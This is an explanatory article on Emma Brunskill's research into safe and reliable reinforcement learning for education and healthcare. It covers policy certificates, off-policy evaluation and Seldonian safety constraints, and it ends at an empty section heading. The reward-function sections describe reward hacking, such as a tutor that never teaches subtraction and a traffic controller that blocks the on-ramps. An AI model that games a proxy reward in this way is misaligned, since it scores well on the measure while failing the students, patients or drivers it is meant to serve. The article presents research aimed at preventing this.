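# Emma Brunskill on safe and reliable reinforcement learning for education and healthcare

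## Who is Emma Brunskill, and what does she say reliable AI requires?

Emma Brunskill is an American computer scientist at Stanford University who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions lead to good outcomes by observing the results of its own. Many of the best-known successes of RL come from games, where a bad move does no harm. Brunskill works on education and healthcare, where each mistake affects a student or a patient and there are few students or patients to learn from. She does most of her research with collaborators, and much of it concerns algorithms that need less experience and mathematical guarantees about how those algorithms behave.

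Brunskill entered the University of Washington at fifteen and graduated in 2000 in computer engineering and physics. She studied for a master's degree in neuroscience at Magdalen College, Oxford, on a Rhodes Scholarship. In 2009 she finished her doctorate at MIT, supervised by Nicholas Roy, with a thesis on efficient sequential decision-making under uncertainty. After a postdoctoral fellowship at Berkeley, she joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2011, then moved in 2017 to Stanford, where she is an associate professor. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected her a Fellow in 2025. Stanford lists two regular courses under her name for 2025–26: CS234, on reinforcement learning, and "Counterfactuals: The Science of What Ifs?".

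### A tutor that learns

In *Lecture 1* of CS234, Brunskill (2026) asks her class to model an AI tutor. The pupil cannot yet add or subtract, and addition is easier. The tutor picks a practice problem and receives a *reward* of +1 if the pupil gets it right and −1 if not. The *state* is what the pupil has mastered so far, and each choice of problem is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each state, such as "give addition until three correct answers in a row, then switch to subtraction". A *trajectory* is the ordered record of one pupil's states, actions and rewards. An RL algorithm uses trajectories to find a policy with a high expected total reward.

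In the exercise, Brunskill asks which problems the tutor will learn to give, and whether this is the best way to optimize for learning. If the pupil answers correctly with probability p, the expected reward for a problem is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Suppose that after some practice the pupil gets 90% of addition problems right and 60% of subtraction problems. The expected reward is then 0.8 for an addition problem and 0.2 for a subtraction problem, so the tutor keeps giving addition. More practice might raise subtraction to 90% as well, but the tutor would give up reward along the way and then get no more per problem than addition already gives. The pupil therefore never learns to subtract, even though the policy is optimal for the reward the designer wrote down. A reward for improvement on a later test of both skills would serve the pupil better, though it would take longer to collect.

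Even with a good reward, the tutor needs experience to learn from. In *Emma Brunskill*, an undated Stanford Engineering interview with the radio host Russ Altman, Brunskill points out that RL systems learned Atari games by trial and error over millions of games, orders of magnitude more than a person needs. This is feasible because another game requires only more computing. But a system that needed 100 million people to work out how best to teach fractions would be of little use, she says, and one that needed a few hundred would be much better. A simulator could in principle replace these people, but Brunskill writes in her research statement that good simulators do not exist for many of the applications she cares about, such as treating advanced liver cancer or training computer technicians.

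### Optimism, and why it speeds up learning

Much of Brunskill's theoretical work rests on *optimism under uncertainty*, a principle for choosing actions when trials are scarce. She explained it to Altman with the example of a diner who tries a dish once and finds it poor. Many people would never order it again, but the chef may just have had a bad day. An optimist orders it again and either finds that it is good or becomes more certain that it is not. A pessimist may keep eating the second-best dish forever, never getting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

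An optimistic algorithm computes the average result so far for each action in each state and adds a margin, which is larger when it has less data on that action in that state. It then plans as if the total were the true value. Trying an action adds data and shrinks the margin, so the algorithm stops favoring actions that looked good only because it had little data on them.

The size of the margin matters a great deal. UBEV, an algorithm that Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, introduced, uses the margin

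√[(2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n]

for an action with n observations (n of at least 3) at a given state and step. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode (one lesson, say, or one course of treatment), and δ the probability of failure that the user will tolerate. Take a small tutor with 10 states, 4 kinds of problem, 5 problems per lesson and δ = 0.05. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the margin is about 0.38 after 100 observations and 0.04 after 10,000. Earlier algorithms of this type used a margin that grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, which forced them to keep retrying every action in every state indefinitely. UBEV's double logarithm grows so slowly that this problem goes away, and in the simulations that Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill ran, learning was markedly faster.

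### What a Uniform-PAC guarantee promises

That paper's larger contribution is a standard for judging learning algorithms. The *optimality gap* in each episode is the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policy in use. Before 2017, theorists mostly summarized the sequence of gaps in one of two ways.

The first, *regret*, is the sum of the gaps, so it is the same whether one patient loses 5 units of benefit or 500 patients lose 0.01 each. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where rare severe complications are very different from frequent minor side effects. Worse, the best achievable regret still grows with the number of episodes, so an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients, as long as this happens rarely enough.

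The second is the *PAC* guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses a tolerance ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap larger than ε stays below a stated limit. The guarantee does not limit smaller gaps, so an algorithm can satisfy it while falling short by ε/2 in every episode. Many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they reach the tolerance.

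A *Uniform-PAC* guarantee applies the PAC guarantee to every ε at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above 1 is below one limit, the number with a gap above 0.1 is below a larger limit, and so on for every smaller positive gap. The limit may grow only polynomially as ε shrinks. The policy therefore converges to the best one with high probability, and Dann and colleagues prove that a good regret bound also follows. UBEV provides this guarantee. Dann and colleagues call Uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" for theoretical guarantees in RL, and Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field since 2018, still treats it as the result that joined two separate lines of theory.

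For someone responsible for patients, though, the promise has a serious limitation, because it caps the number of bad episodes but gives no way to identify them. A doctor who knows that at most 1,000 patients will receive poor recommendations still cannot tell whether a particular patient is one of them.

### Certificates before each episode

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper with Brunskill as senior author, requires the algorithm to output a range before each episode that contains the expected reward of the policy it is about to use. It must also output an *optimality certificate*, which is an upper limit on that policy's gap. A person can read the certificate and step in, for example by choosing the patient's treatment directly.

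An optimistic algorithm already computes an upper estimate that is, with high probability, at least as high as the reward of the best policy. It then uses the same data to compute a lower estimate for the policy it is about to follow. The certificate is the difference between the two. If the upper estimate is 4.6 and the lower estimate is 3.9, the policy can fall short of the best one by at most 0.7. An algorithm could trivially satisfy the requirement by reporting the largest possible gap every time, so the definition also limits either the sum of the certificates or the number of large ones. The lower estimates also allow tighter margins, which speeds up learning.

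Certificates are most useful when people differ. A system may have a good policy for common kinds of patient but almost no experience with an unusual one, and a version of the algorithm that uses background information can issue a separate certificate for each. This version was tested in a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode, in which the mix of cases changed abruptly after two million episodes. Performance dropped after the change, and the certificates rose at the same time. Over the whole run, the certificates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true gaps, which the algorithm could not observe.

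This is encouraging evidence that a certificate can serve as an alarm, but it comes from four million simulated episodes, which schools and hospitals don't have. The theory also suggests that a lot of data may be needed. For the small tutor above, the bound on the number of lessons in which the basic algorithm issues a certificate above 0.5 (out of a possible 5) is about 104,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case bound. Brunskill notes in her research statement that RL does far better in practice, and part of her later theory gives tighter bounds for easier problems. Still, a certificate that is valid from the first lesson can remain too large to be useful for a very long time.

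The certificate has two further limits. It bounds the *expected* reward, an average over chance, so a policy with an excellent certificate may still seriously harm an occasional patient. Dann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certificates for bad-case outcomes as future work. The proofs also assume a finite set of states and actions, with background information entering in a simple linear way. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate falls below the tolerance, but warns that applying guarantees for linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence. One open problem he lists is extending Uniform-PAC to large neural networks under conditions that one can check from data.

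Brunskill has also worked on a quite different approach to fast learning. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on many decision tasks. The resulting Decision-Pretrained Transformer can learn a new task from the record of interactions in its input, without any change to its parameters. It learns quickly because it was trained on other tasks, so how well it does depends a good deal on how closely those tasks resemble the new one.

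### What she says reliability requires

Brunskill wants guarantees partly so that people other than her own PhD students can apply these algorithms in many fields. In the Stanford Engineering interview, she says this requires the algorithms to have strong, known properties. She compares this to verifying the software for an aircraft's autopilot, and thinks RL will need guarantees of this type to be robust enough for the real world. In the abstract of her March 2019 talk, *Better Reinforcement Learning for Human in the Loop Systems* (Brunskill, 2019), she described the aim as "transparent, accountable" RL that interacts beneficially with people. The autopilot comparison sets a demanding standard, because software verification can prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, whereas the guarantees above hold with a chosen probability and only if the mathematical model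 fits the pupil or patient. Both kinds of guarantee also depend on someone having specified the right goal.

Brunskill told Altman that choosing the reward is one of the core challenges. Games come with a score, but in education people care about whether pupils graduate from high school or find work, and those outcomes take years to observe. Designers therefore use a *proxy reward*, which is easy to measure and which they hope goes along with the real aim. In education this may be test performance. The tutor that only ever sets addition problems shows what can happen when the proxy doesn't match the aim. A policy certificate would not protect against this, because the tutor would in fact be close to optimal by that reward.

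She has since worked on a remedy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the observation that rewards written by people are frequently misaligned with what those people want. Reward hacking is the result: a system scores highly on the proxy and fails at the real aim. One of their examples is a traffic controller with average speed as its reward, which might have cars block the on-ramps to keep the highway clear. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it, in a loop:

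1. An RL algorithm finds the best policy for the current reward.
2. A person compares trajectories from that policy with trajectories from a reference policy, such as one already in use, and says which they prefer.
3. The method adjusts the correction to fit these preferences. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, it favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. Where the proxy ranked a pair correctly, it tries to leave the reward alone.

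The third step is based on the idea that most harmful proxies reward a few kinds of behavior too highly, so a few corrections may suffice. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer preferences. But those preferences came from a standard mathematical model of human choice. Real teachers or doctors may be less consistent, and may not notice what is wrong with a trajectory.

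Brunskill thinks some requirements should be constraints rather than part of the reward. A system that maximizes an average can harm a minority in the process, and she wants designers to be able to rule this out. Her example for Altman was a program that predicts test scores to within one point for men but only to within ten points for women, or that systematically underpredicts women's scores. A designer can write the largest acceptable difference as a mathematical condition, and the algorithm then has to look for the best solution that satisfies it. She says this makes the computation harder but still possible. She credits much of the work to her collaboration with Philip Thomas, a former postdoctoral researcher in her group, with whom she co-wrote a 2019 article in *Science* on such constraints.

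A constraint that increases equality sometimes leaves everyone better off and sometimes makes the result less accurate for one group. Altman remarked that the choice then becomes one for society, and Brunskill agreed that "ultimately it shouldn't be computer scientists that are making these calls". She added that regulations already forbid systematic discrimination in many cases, and that constraints are a way to make algorithms comply with such decisions. This division of labor seems right, though it leaves computer scientists with plenty of influence, because somebody still has to translate a law against discrimination into a formula, and different formulas can favor different people.

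Brunskill made her most direct comments on AI in general in April 2022, in *Alumni Q&A* for the Rhodes Trust (Brunskill, 2022). Asked whether AI frightened or excited her, she wrote that she was in awe of its progress and thought it essential to be aware of its potential for harm, whether intentional or through careless use. She supported impact statements at the end of research papers and an ethics review for internal funding proposals at Stanford. She hoped that these, together with "thoughtful regulation", would help maximize the benefits, but did not say what such regulation should contain. She also worried that technology giants use RL to maximize video viewing times, while organizations working on prenatal care or child literacy rarely have access to anything similar.

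Her teaching now covers alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The Winter 2026 schedule in Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* for CS234 includes training from human feedback and ends with a session on "Alignment, Impacts". Stanford Embedded Ethics' *Reinforcement Learning* describes an ethics component in which students consider whether a chatbot should align with a user's intentions, preferences or best interests, or with what is morally right. The course rules also forbid students from listing a language model as a collaborator on the final project, on the grounds that generative AI cannot currently accept fault or responsibility.

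On May 3, 2026, Brunskill gave a keynote at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. Her biography in AISTATS's *Keynote* (2026) lists her laboratory as part of AI Safety @Stanford and names her as an associate director of the Stanford Causal Science Center. No public statement by her on extreme risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, has been found. Her affiliation with a safety group and her research on reward hacking are not grounds for attributing a position to her.

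## Can a new policy be judged from old records before anyone is exposed to it?

A policy certificate comes from an algorithm that is already making decisions about people. Schools and hospitals would usually like to know how well a policy works before they use it, and they have years of records of what teachers and doctors did and how it turned out. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how well a new policy, the *target policy*, would do. The records come from a different policy, the *behavior policy*, which may be an older program or just the habits of the staff. They contain only the results of the actions that were taken, so the analyst has to infer the results of the others.

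### Reweighting the records

The basic method is *importance sampling*, which gives each past trajectory a weight according to how much likelier the target policy was to take the recorded actions. For n trajectories with total rewards G₁ to Gₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the estimate is

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

A trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at each of its steps, where each ratio is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behavior policy's probability of that action. The chance that a pupil or patient responds to an action in a given way is the same under both policies, so it cancels out. The method therefore needs no theory of how pupils learn or patients recover.

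Suppose the behavior policy picks each of two actions half the time and the target policy picks the first one 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the first action and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the second. If the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, half the records have a weighted reward of 1.8 and the rest have 0. The average is 0.9, the target policy's expected reward. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average across possible sets of records, if the analyst knows the behavior policy's probabilities and that policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take.

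The estimate becomes much less reliable with ten decisions in a row. The largest possible weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, for the trajectory that takes the first action every time. The target policy would produce that trajectory 35% of the time, but the behavior policy produces it only once in 1,024 attempts. A set of 1,000 records has a 38% chance of not containing it, in which case the estimate leaves out more than a third of what the target policy would do. If it appears twice, it counts for about double what it should. A rule of thumb is to divide the number of records by the mean squared weight, here 1.64¹⁰ or about 141, so 1,000 trajectories carry roughly as much information as 7 collected under the target policy. With 20 decisions, the largest weight is about 127,000, and the 1,000 trajectories carry less information than a single one collected under the target policy.

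Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) point out in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* that this exponential growth in variance is general. A common remedy, *weighted* importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It has lower variance but some bias, which disappears as records accumulate. With a single record, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is the reward in that record, which is evidence about the old policy rather than the new one. Brunskill writes that people often overlook importance sampling because of its variance, although she got accurate estimates from it for a game that teaches fractions.

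### Adding a model

Researchers can instead fit a model of how pupils or patients respond and simulate the target policy in it. This avoids multiplying weights, so the estimate varies much less from one set of records to another. But if the model leaves out something important, the estimate can stay wrong however many records there are.

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. For a single decision, it averages the following over the records:

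v + w(r − q)

Here v is the model's prediction for the target policy, q is its prediction for the recorded action, and r is the reward that followed. In the example above, suppose the first action succeeds 90% of the time and the second 30%, so the target policy is worth 0.84. A model that predicts 80% for the first action and 30% for the second predicts 0.75 for the policy. The corrections average 0.5 × 1.8 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.09, which makes up the difference. Because the weights multiply only the model's errors, not the whole rewards, a good model also reduces the noise. The estimate tends to be good if either the model is accurate or the analyst knows the behavior policy's probabilities, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

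Nan Jiang and Lihong Li extended this method from single decisions to sequences. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) then introduced a weighted version in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulations, it beat every other estimator based on importance sampling, but the model alone sometimes did better. When outcomes are partly random, even a perfect model mispredicts individual results, and large weights magnify those errors.

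Their second estimator, MAGIC ("model and guided importance sampling combining"), computes a series of estimates ranging from the pure model to the pure weighted doubly robust estimate. Those in between use the weighted doubly robust method for the earlier steps and the model for the rest. MAGIC then takes the weighted average that minimizes the estimated mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

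Bias is hard to estimate because it depends on the policy's true value, which is unknown. Thomas and Brunskill put a confidence interval around the doubly robust estimate and measure another estimate's bias as its distance outside that interval. With few records, the interval is wide, most estimates look unbiased, and MAGIC favors the model's estimate, which varies less. As records accumulate, the interval narrows and an inaccurate model gets less weight.

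They tested MAGIC on small simulated problems, some of which they designed to make particular methods fail:

- Where the model could not represent the problem, its error stopped falling. MAGIC avoided this by relying on the doubly robust estimate.
- Where the model was soon accurate, it beat the doubly robust estimate by a wide margin. MAGIC came close to it without quite matching it.
- Where important facts were hidden only early on, as when a tutor does not yet know what a student understands, MAGIC beat every alternative. A version that could only mix the two extremes did worse.

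The improvements were often orders of magnitude, though on problems far simpler than those in a hospital. Brunskill reports that in a 2020 comparison of methods, MAGIC still outperformed the others in some settings, though apparently not in all.

### Why the worse policy can win

People usually evaluate policies to choose between them, and an unbiased estimate may not be good enough for that. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method *fair* if, whenever it chooses between two policies, it picks the better one at least half the time. They show that importance sampling can fail this test.

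One of their examples is a chain of ten states. Going left earns 1 and leads back to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last state, where it earns 10 every time. The behavior policy goes each way half the time for 200 steps. One candidate policy goes left 99% of the time, and the other goes right 99% of the time and is far better. Both differ from the behavior policy by the same amount. With 1,000 trajectories, importance sampling gave the left-going policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. The records seldom contain the long run of right moves that leads to the large reward. When they do, that trajectory gets an enormous weight, so the importance sampling estimate can be right on average but too low in most sets of records.

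Trajectories of different lengths cause a similar problem. In another example, half the trajectories last 2 steps and half last 80. One policy does well on the short ones and has a value of about 1.4, while the other does well on the long ones and has a value of about 40. Their median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 and 0.01, respectively. The weight for an 80-step trajectory is a product of 80 ratios and is nearly always tiny, so the long trajectories contribute little to the estimate. This is a serious concern for education because pupils can quit a program they dislike, and the policy that drives them away then gets the higher estimate.

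Doroudi and colleagues offer two remedies. An algorithm can select neither policy unless the gap between the estimates exceeds a margin based on the largest possible weights, but these margins are so wide that it would often select neither. Alternatively, it can make a separate estimate for each trajectory length and combine them. In their simulations, this second method's choices mostly matched those of a direct trial of both policies, though it could still favor the worse policy when the two were close. They also note that fairness is not guaranteed when importance sampling is combined with a model, as it is in MAGIC.

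### Facts missing from the medical record

Everything so far assumes that the records include every fact that affected both the decision and the outcome. This is rarely true in medicine, because much of what doctors learn by looking at patients and talking to them never reaches the database. For instance, an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also makes death more likely. An analyst who doesn't know about the heart condition may blame the delay for all of the harm. Statisticians call a missing fact like this an *unobserved confounder*.

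No method can correct for hidden facts if their influence is unlimited. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), by Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, with Brunskill as senior author, therefore sets a limit, called Γ. It is the largest factor by which hidden facts may change the odds of a doctor choosing one treatment over another for two patients whose records look identical. At Γ = 1, hidden facts make no difference to those odds. At Γ = 2, one patient may have even odds of receiving antibiotics while the other has odds of two to one.

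If hidden facts affect every decision, even a small Γ can make off-policy evaluation badly wrong. Namkoong and colleagues describe a case in which treatment does nothing, half of all patients recover anyway, and doctors are slightly more likely to treat those who will. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, their formula implies that 32 of every 33 patients treated all ten times recover. Even with unlimited records, off-policy evaluation would then estimate a recovery rate of 97% for "always treat" and 3% for "never treat", when the true rate is 50% for both.

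They therefore consider cases where hidden facts affect only one known decision, such as the first one after a patient arrives, with staff following standard protocols from then on. Their method finds the lowest and highest values the target policy could have, given the records and the chosen Γ. A crude lower limit comes from dividing the weights of good outcomes by Γ and multiplying those of bad outcomes by Γ, but this gives very wide limits. To tighten them, the method fits a model that predicts the outcome from the patient's history and penalizes overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates, which makes the predictions conservative.

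They tried this on two simulations, where the true values are known. In the sepsis simulation, giving antibiotics immediately was better than withholding them at first, but standard off-policy evaluation exaggerated the benefit. When they generated data with a true Γ of 5, their method showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The crude limits stopped being informative at a Γ of 1.75.

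The autism simulation, based on a real trial, compared two ways to help minimally verbal children speak. One used a speech-generating device throughout. The other began with a therapist and added the device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. In a version where the second approach was worse, standard evaluation ranked it higher, but the new limits correctly showed that hidden facts could explain its apparent advantage. In a version where the second approach was better, the method could confirm this up to Γ = 4.2.

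These results are useful, but Γ can't be determined from the data alone, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest choosing it with the help of the doctors who made the decisions. The restriction to one decision is also strong, since a doctor who notices something unrecorded when a patient arrives may well notice something else the next day.

### Clinicians' checks, and pessimism

Doctors can also help by inspecting the records that an estimate depends on most. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, calculate how much the estimate would change without a single transition (one step of one patient's treatment). For importance sampling, they do this for whole trajectories. They flag any transition whose removal changes the estimate by more than a threshold, 5% in their tests, and ask a clinician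 whether it looks typical.

They applied this to real intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The target policy was to give each patient the most common treatment among similar cases. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions. One of these, in which a patient's blood pressure appeared to plunge and nobody treated it, changed the estimate by 29%. An intensive-care doctor noted that the patient was alert, with otherwise stable readings, and concluded that the low value was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another case, treatment seemed to come one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected these entries, neither transition had a large influence on the estimate.

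Finding two such errors among six flags is a good use of a doctor's time. But the check works best for isolated oddities. If a hidden factor slightly distorts thousands of records, it may not make any single record stand out. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate can fail in many other ways.

Sometimes a flagged transition leads to a dead end, where no similar patient received the treatment that the target policy would give next. The records then cannot support an evaluation, and this can be determined without a doctor's review. In a cancer simulation with such a gap, the estimate was off by 38%.

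An algorithm that searches for the best policy can easily choose one that falls in these gaps. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients recovered on a common treatment, and all four patients who received a rare one recovered. The rare treatment has the higher average, but a treatment that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all four patients. If 20 such treatments are each given to four patients, there is a 72% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. *Pessimistic* batch RL ("batch" because it learns from a fixed set of records) ranks actions by a cautious lower estimate instead of the average. Here the 95% lower limits are about 68% for the common treatment and 47% for the rare one, so the common treatment ranks higher.

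This pessimism is the reverse of the optimism that speeds up exploration. An optimistic algorithm that tries a poor treatment gets new data that correct the mistake, but an algorithm working from old records gets no new data until patients are already receiving its policy. A pessimistic algorithm may, however, pass over a rarely used treatment that is better. Namkoong and colleagues see promise in the related approach of considering only policies that overlap enough with past practice, partly because such policies are also easier to evaluate.

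### How far off might the estimate be?

A hospital also needs to know how much of an estimate could be due to chance. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value 95% of the time. Most intervals in this field cover only the average reward, which can be high even when a few patients do very badly. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) instead use weighted records to estimate the share of people who would end up at or below each level of reward. They put confidence limits on this share at several levels and join them into a band around the whole distribution. They use the band to derive limits on the average, the median, the variance and the average of the worst outcomes, all of which hold at once with the chosen probability. The limits on the average were competitive with those from a specialized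 method, but limits on the worst outcomes took more data to narrow. The method also has the exponential variance of importance sampling.

Synthetic data might ease the shortage of records. A generative model trained on real patients can produce thousands of artificial ones treated under the target policy. But in *PERRY*, another paper with Brunskill as senior author, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) show that simply pooling the real and artificial patients can give a misleading estimate. In their test on hospital records, the resulting interval was 0.711 to 0.719, but the true value was 0.746. The many artificial patients narrowed the interval without making the model more accurate.

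Their main method, DR-PPI, uses the real records to correct the synthetic ones:

1. Split the real trajectories into two halves and train a generative model on one half.
2. Generate many synthetic trajectories under the target policy and average their rewards.
3. For each real trajectory in the other half, take its importance-weighted reward and subtract the average reward of synthetic trajectories that begin in the same state.
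4. Add the average of these differences to the synthetic average.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results. The interval's width comes from the variation in both the synthetic rewards and the differences.

If the model overestimates patients' outcomes by 0.1, the synthetic average is 0.1 too high and the correction is 0.1 lower. The model's bias therefore cancels on average, even if the model is poor.

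A companion method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for people who start in a particular state, such as patients at the same stage of a disease. It pairs real and synthetic trajectories that share a starting state and measures how much their rewards differ. It then reweights these differences to fit the target policy and adds their central 95% range to the synthetic estimate. Exact matches are rare in detailed data, so CP-Gen pools near matches when computing the weights, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

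Mandyam and colleagues tested how often the 95% intervals contained the true value, using 25 runs for the robot and 50 for each of the other settings. The last column of the table shows the shorter of two standard intervals that use only real records.

| Setting | DR-PPI coverage | CP-Gen coverage | DR-PPI interval length | Importance-sampling interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory simulation | 96% | 98% | 1,918 | 1,930 |
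| Sepsis simulation | 96% | 92% | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Robot simulation | 96% | 92% | 282 | 272 |
| Hospital records | 98% | 94% | 1.19 | 1.09 |

The coverage is good. CP-Gen's 92% for sepsis is little concern on its own, since a method with exactly 95% coverage would have measured coverage that low in about a quarter of such tests. The interval lengths are less impressive. DR-PPI's intervals were clearly shorter only for sepsis, because its correction still relies on importance weights and so keeps most of their variance. Its interval for the hospital records ran from 0.29 to 1.48, which is too wide to settle many decisions. Mandyam and colleagues recommend using the narrower of the DR-PPI and standard intervals, but choosing after seeing both can itself reduce coverage, and they leave a rigorous rule to future work.

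The guarantees also have conditions. DR-PPI's guarantee holds only as the numbers of real and synthetic trajectories grow large, and it does not account for the common practice of capping extreme weights. CP-Gen's guarantee assumes that similar patients receive similar treatment and respond in similar ways. Both methods need the behavior policy's probabilities, which a hospital has to estimate. In the inventory simulation, where each of 11 actions had a probability of about 9%, errors of one percentage point in ten of them cut coverage to 90% for DR-PPI and 84% for CP-Gen. Errors of three points cut it to 72% and 80%.

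Another weakness of the hospital test is that its two groups of patients may not be comparable. It used patients who received low doses of potassium to predict the results of a high-dose policy, then checked the predictions against the actual results of patients who received high doses. Doctors presumably had reasons for giving some patients more, and those reasons may also have affected the outcomes. The same problem of hidden facts arises in sepsis, and PERRY's intervals don't account for it.

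## How does the Seldonian framework limit the chance of a named harm?

Even with a good estimate of a new policy's results, someone must still decide whether the policy is safe enough to use. The Seldonian framework builds that decision into the learning algorithm. The user names a harm, sets a limit on it, and chooses the highest acceptable chance of exceeding that limit. The algorithm returns a solution only if the data give enough evidence that the solution meets the limit.

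*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, introduced the Seldonian framework. According to the paper's contribution note, Philip Thomas conceived the idea, with early guidance from Andrew Barto, and Thomas and Brunskill developed the formal framework. Thomas and Brunskill also focused on the reinforcement learning experiments, Thomas and Bruno Castro da Silva on the regression experiments, and Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun on the classification experiments. All six wrote the paper.

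The name refers to Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require robots to be certain that an action is harmless, which paralyzes them because they never can be. Seldon's remedy is to reason about safety in terms of probability. The Stanford News press release seems to credit Seldon with the three laws, but they come from Asimov's robot stories.

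### The trouble with penalties

A standard learning algorithm searches for the solution with the highest score. To discourage a harm, the user can subtract a penalty, the amount of harm multiplied by a number λ, from the score. If λ is too small, the harm continues, and if it is too large, the solution performs poorly on its main task. Thomas and colleagues object that the user, who may be a doctor with no training in statistics, must do further data analysis to find the right value.

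They illustrate this with a program that predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. They generated data for two equally large groups, with average aptitudes of 1 and −1 on a scale of roughly −3 to 3. Because résumés are a noisy guide to aptitude, the most accurate straight line pulls predictions toward the middle, to an average of 0.67 for the first group and −0.67 for the second. The program therefore underrates the first group and overrates the second, and more data would not help. This happens even though the data contain no bias and the program isn't given applicants' group membership.

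A λ of about 4.9 reduced the average gap between the two groups' errors from 0.67 to 0.1. But the researchers found this value by running many simulations, which a user with one set of records can't do. Even with a suitable λ, a small sample can make an unfair solution look fair.

### The constraint and the algorithm

A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the solution it produces from the data, such as a policy. The function g measures harm, and the user defines it so that any value above zero is unacceptable. If the limit is 5% of patients harmed, g is the true share of patients the policy would harm, minus 0.05. The largest acceptable probability of returning a solution that breaks the limit is δ. The user must be able to recognize the harm in a record but doesn't need to know which solutions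 cause it.

The usual algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data in two. The paper's regression algorithms use 20% to choose a solution and keep 80% for testing it.
2. Use the first part to select one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. A search through many solutions tends to find some that look safe by luck, so one version doubles the margin it expects to need.
3. Run a safety test on the second part. This computes an upper limit on the candidate's harm that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
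4. Return the candidate if the upper limit is acceptable. Otherwise return No Solution Found, in which case the user can keep the existing policy.

The guarantee comes from the safety test, so it holds even if the second step produces poor candidates, which only make No Solution Found a more common result. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would also satisfy the constraint, so researchers also report how often their algorithms return a useful solution.

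The strictest version of the test uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, which works for any independent measurements within a known range. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, it adds this margin to the observed rate:

√[ln(1/δ) / (2m)]

where m is the number of held-out cases. With a harm limit of 5% and δ = 0.05, the test gives these results:

| Held-out cases | Observed harm | Margin | Upper limit | Output |
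|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.9 points | 4.9% | Candidate |
| 1,000 | 2% | 3.9 points | 5.9% | No Solution Found |
| 5,000 | 2% | 1.7 points | 3.7% | Candidate |

With fewer than 600 cases, the margin alone exceeds 5 points, so a candidate would fail even if it harmed nobody in the test.

In this example, the 5% harm limit is a share of people, while the 5% for δ is a probability over training data. If researchers repeated the procedure with many fresh data sets, at most 5% of the runs would return a policy that actually harms more than 5% of people. The policy might harm far more than 5% in those runs, and it may still harm up to 5% in the others.

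δ limits the chance that a run returns an unsafe policy, and a run that ends in No Solution Found counts as safe. The chance that a returned policy is unsafe can therefore be higher than δ. If every candidate is unsafe and δ is 0.05, the algorithm will return nothing at least 95% of the time, but any policy it does return will be unsafe.

### Trading certainty for data

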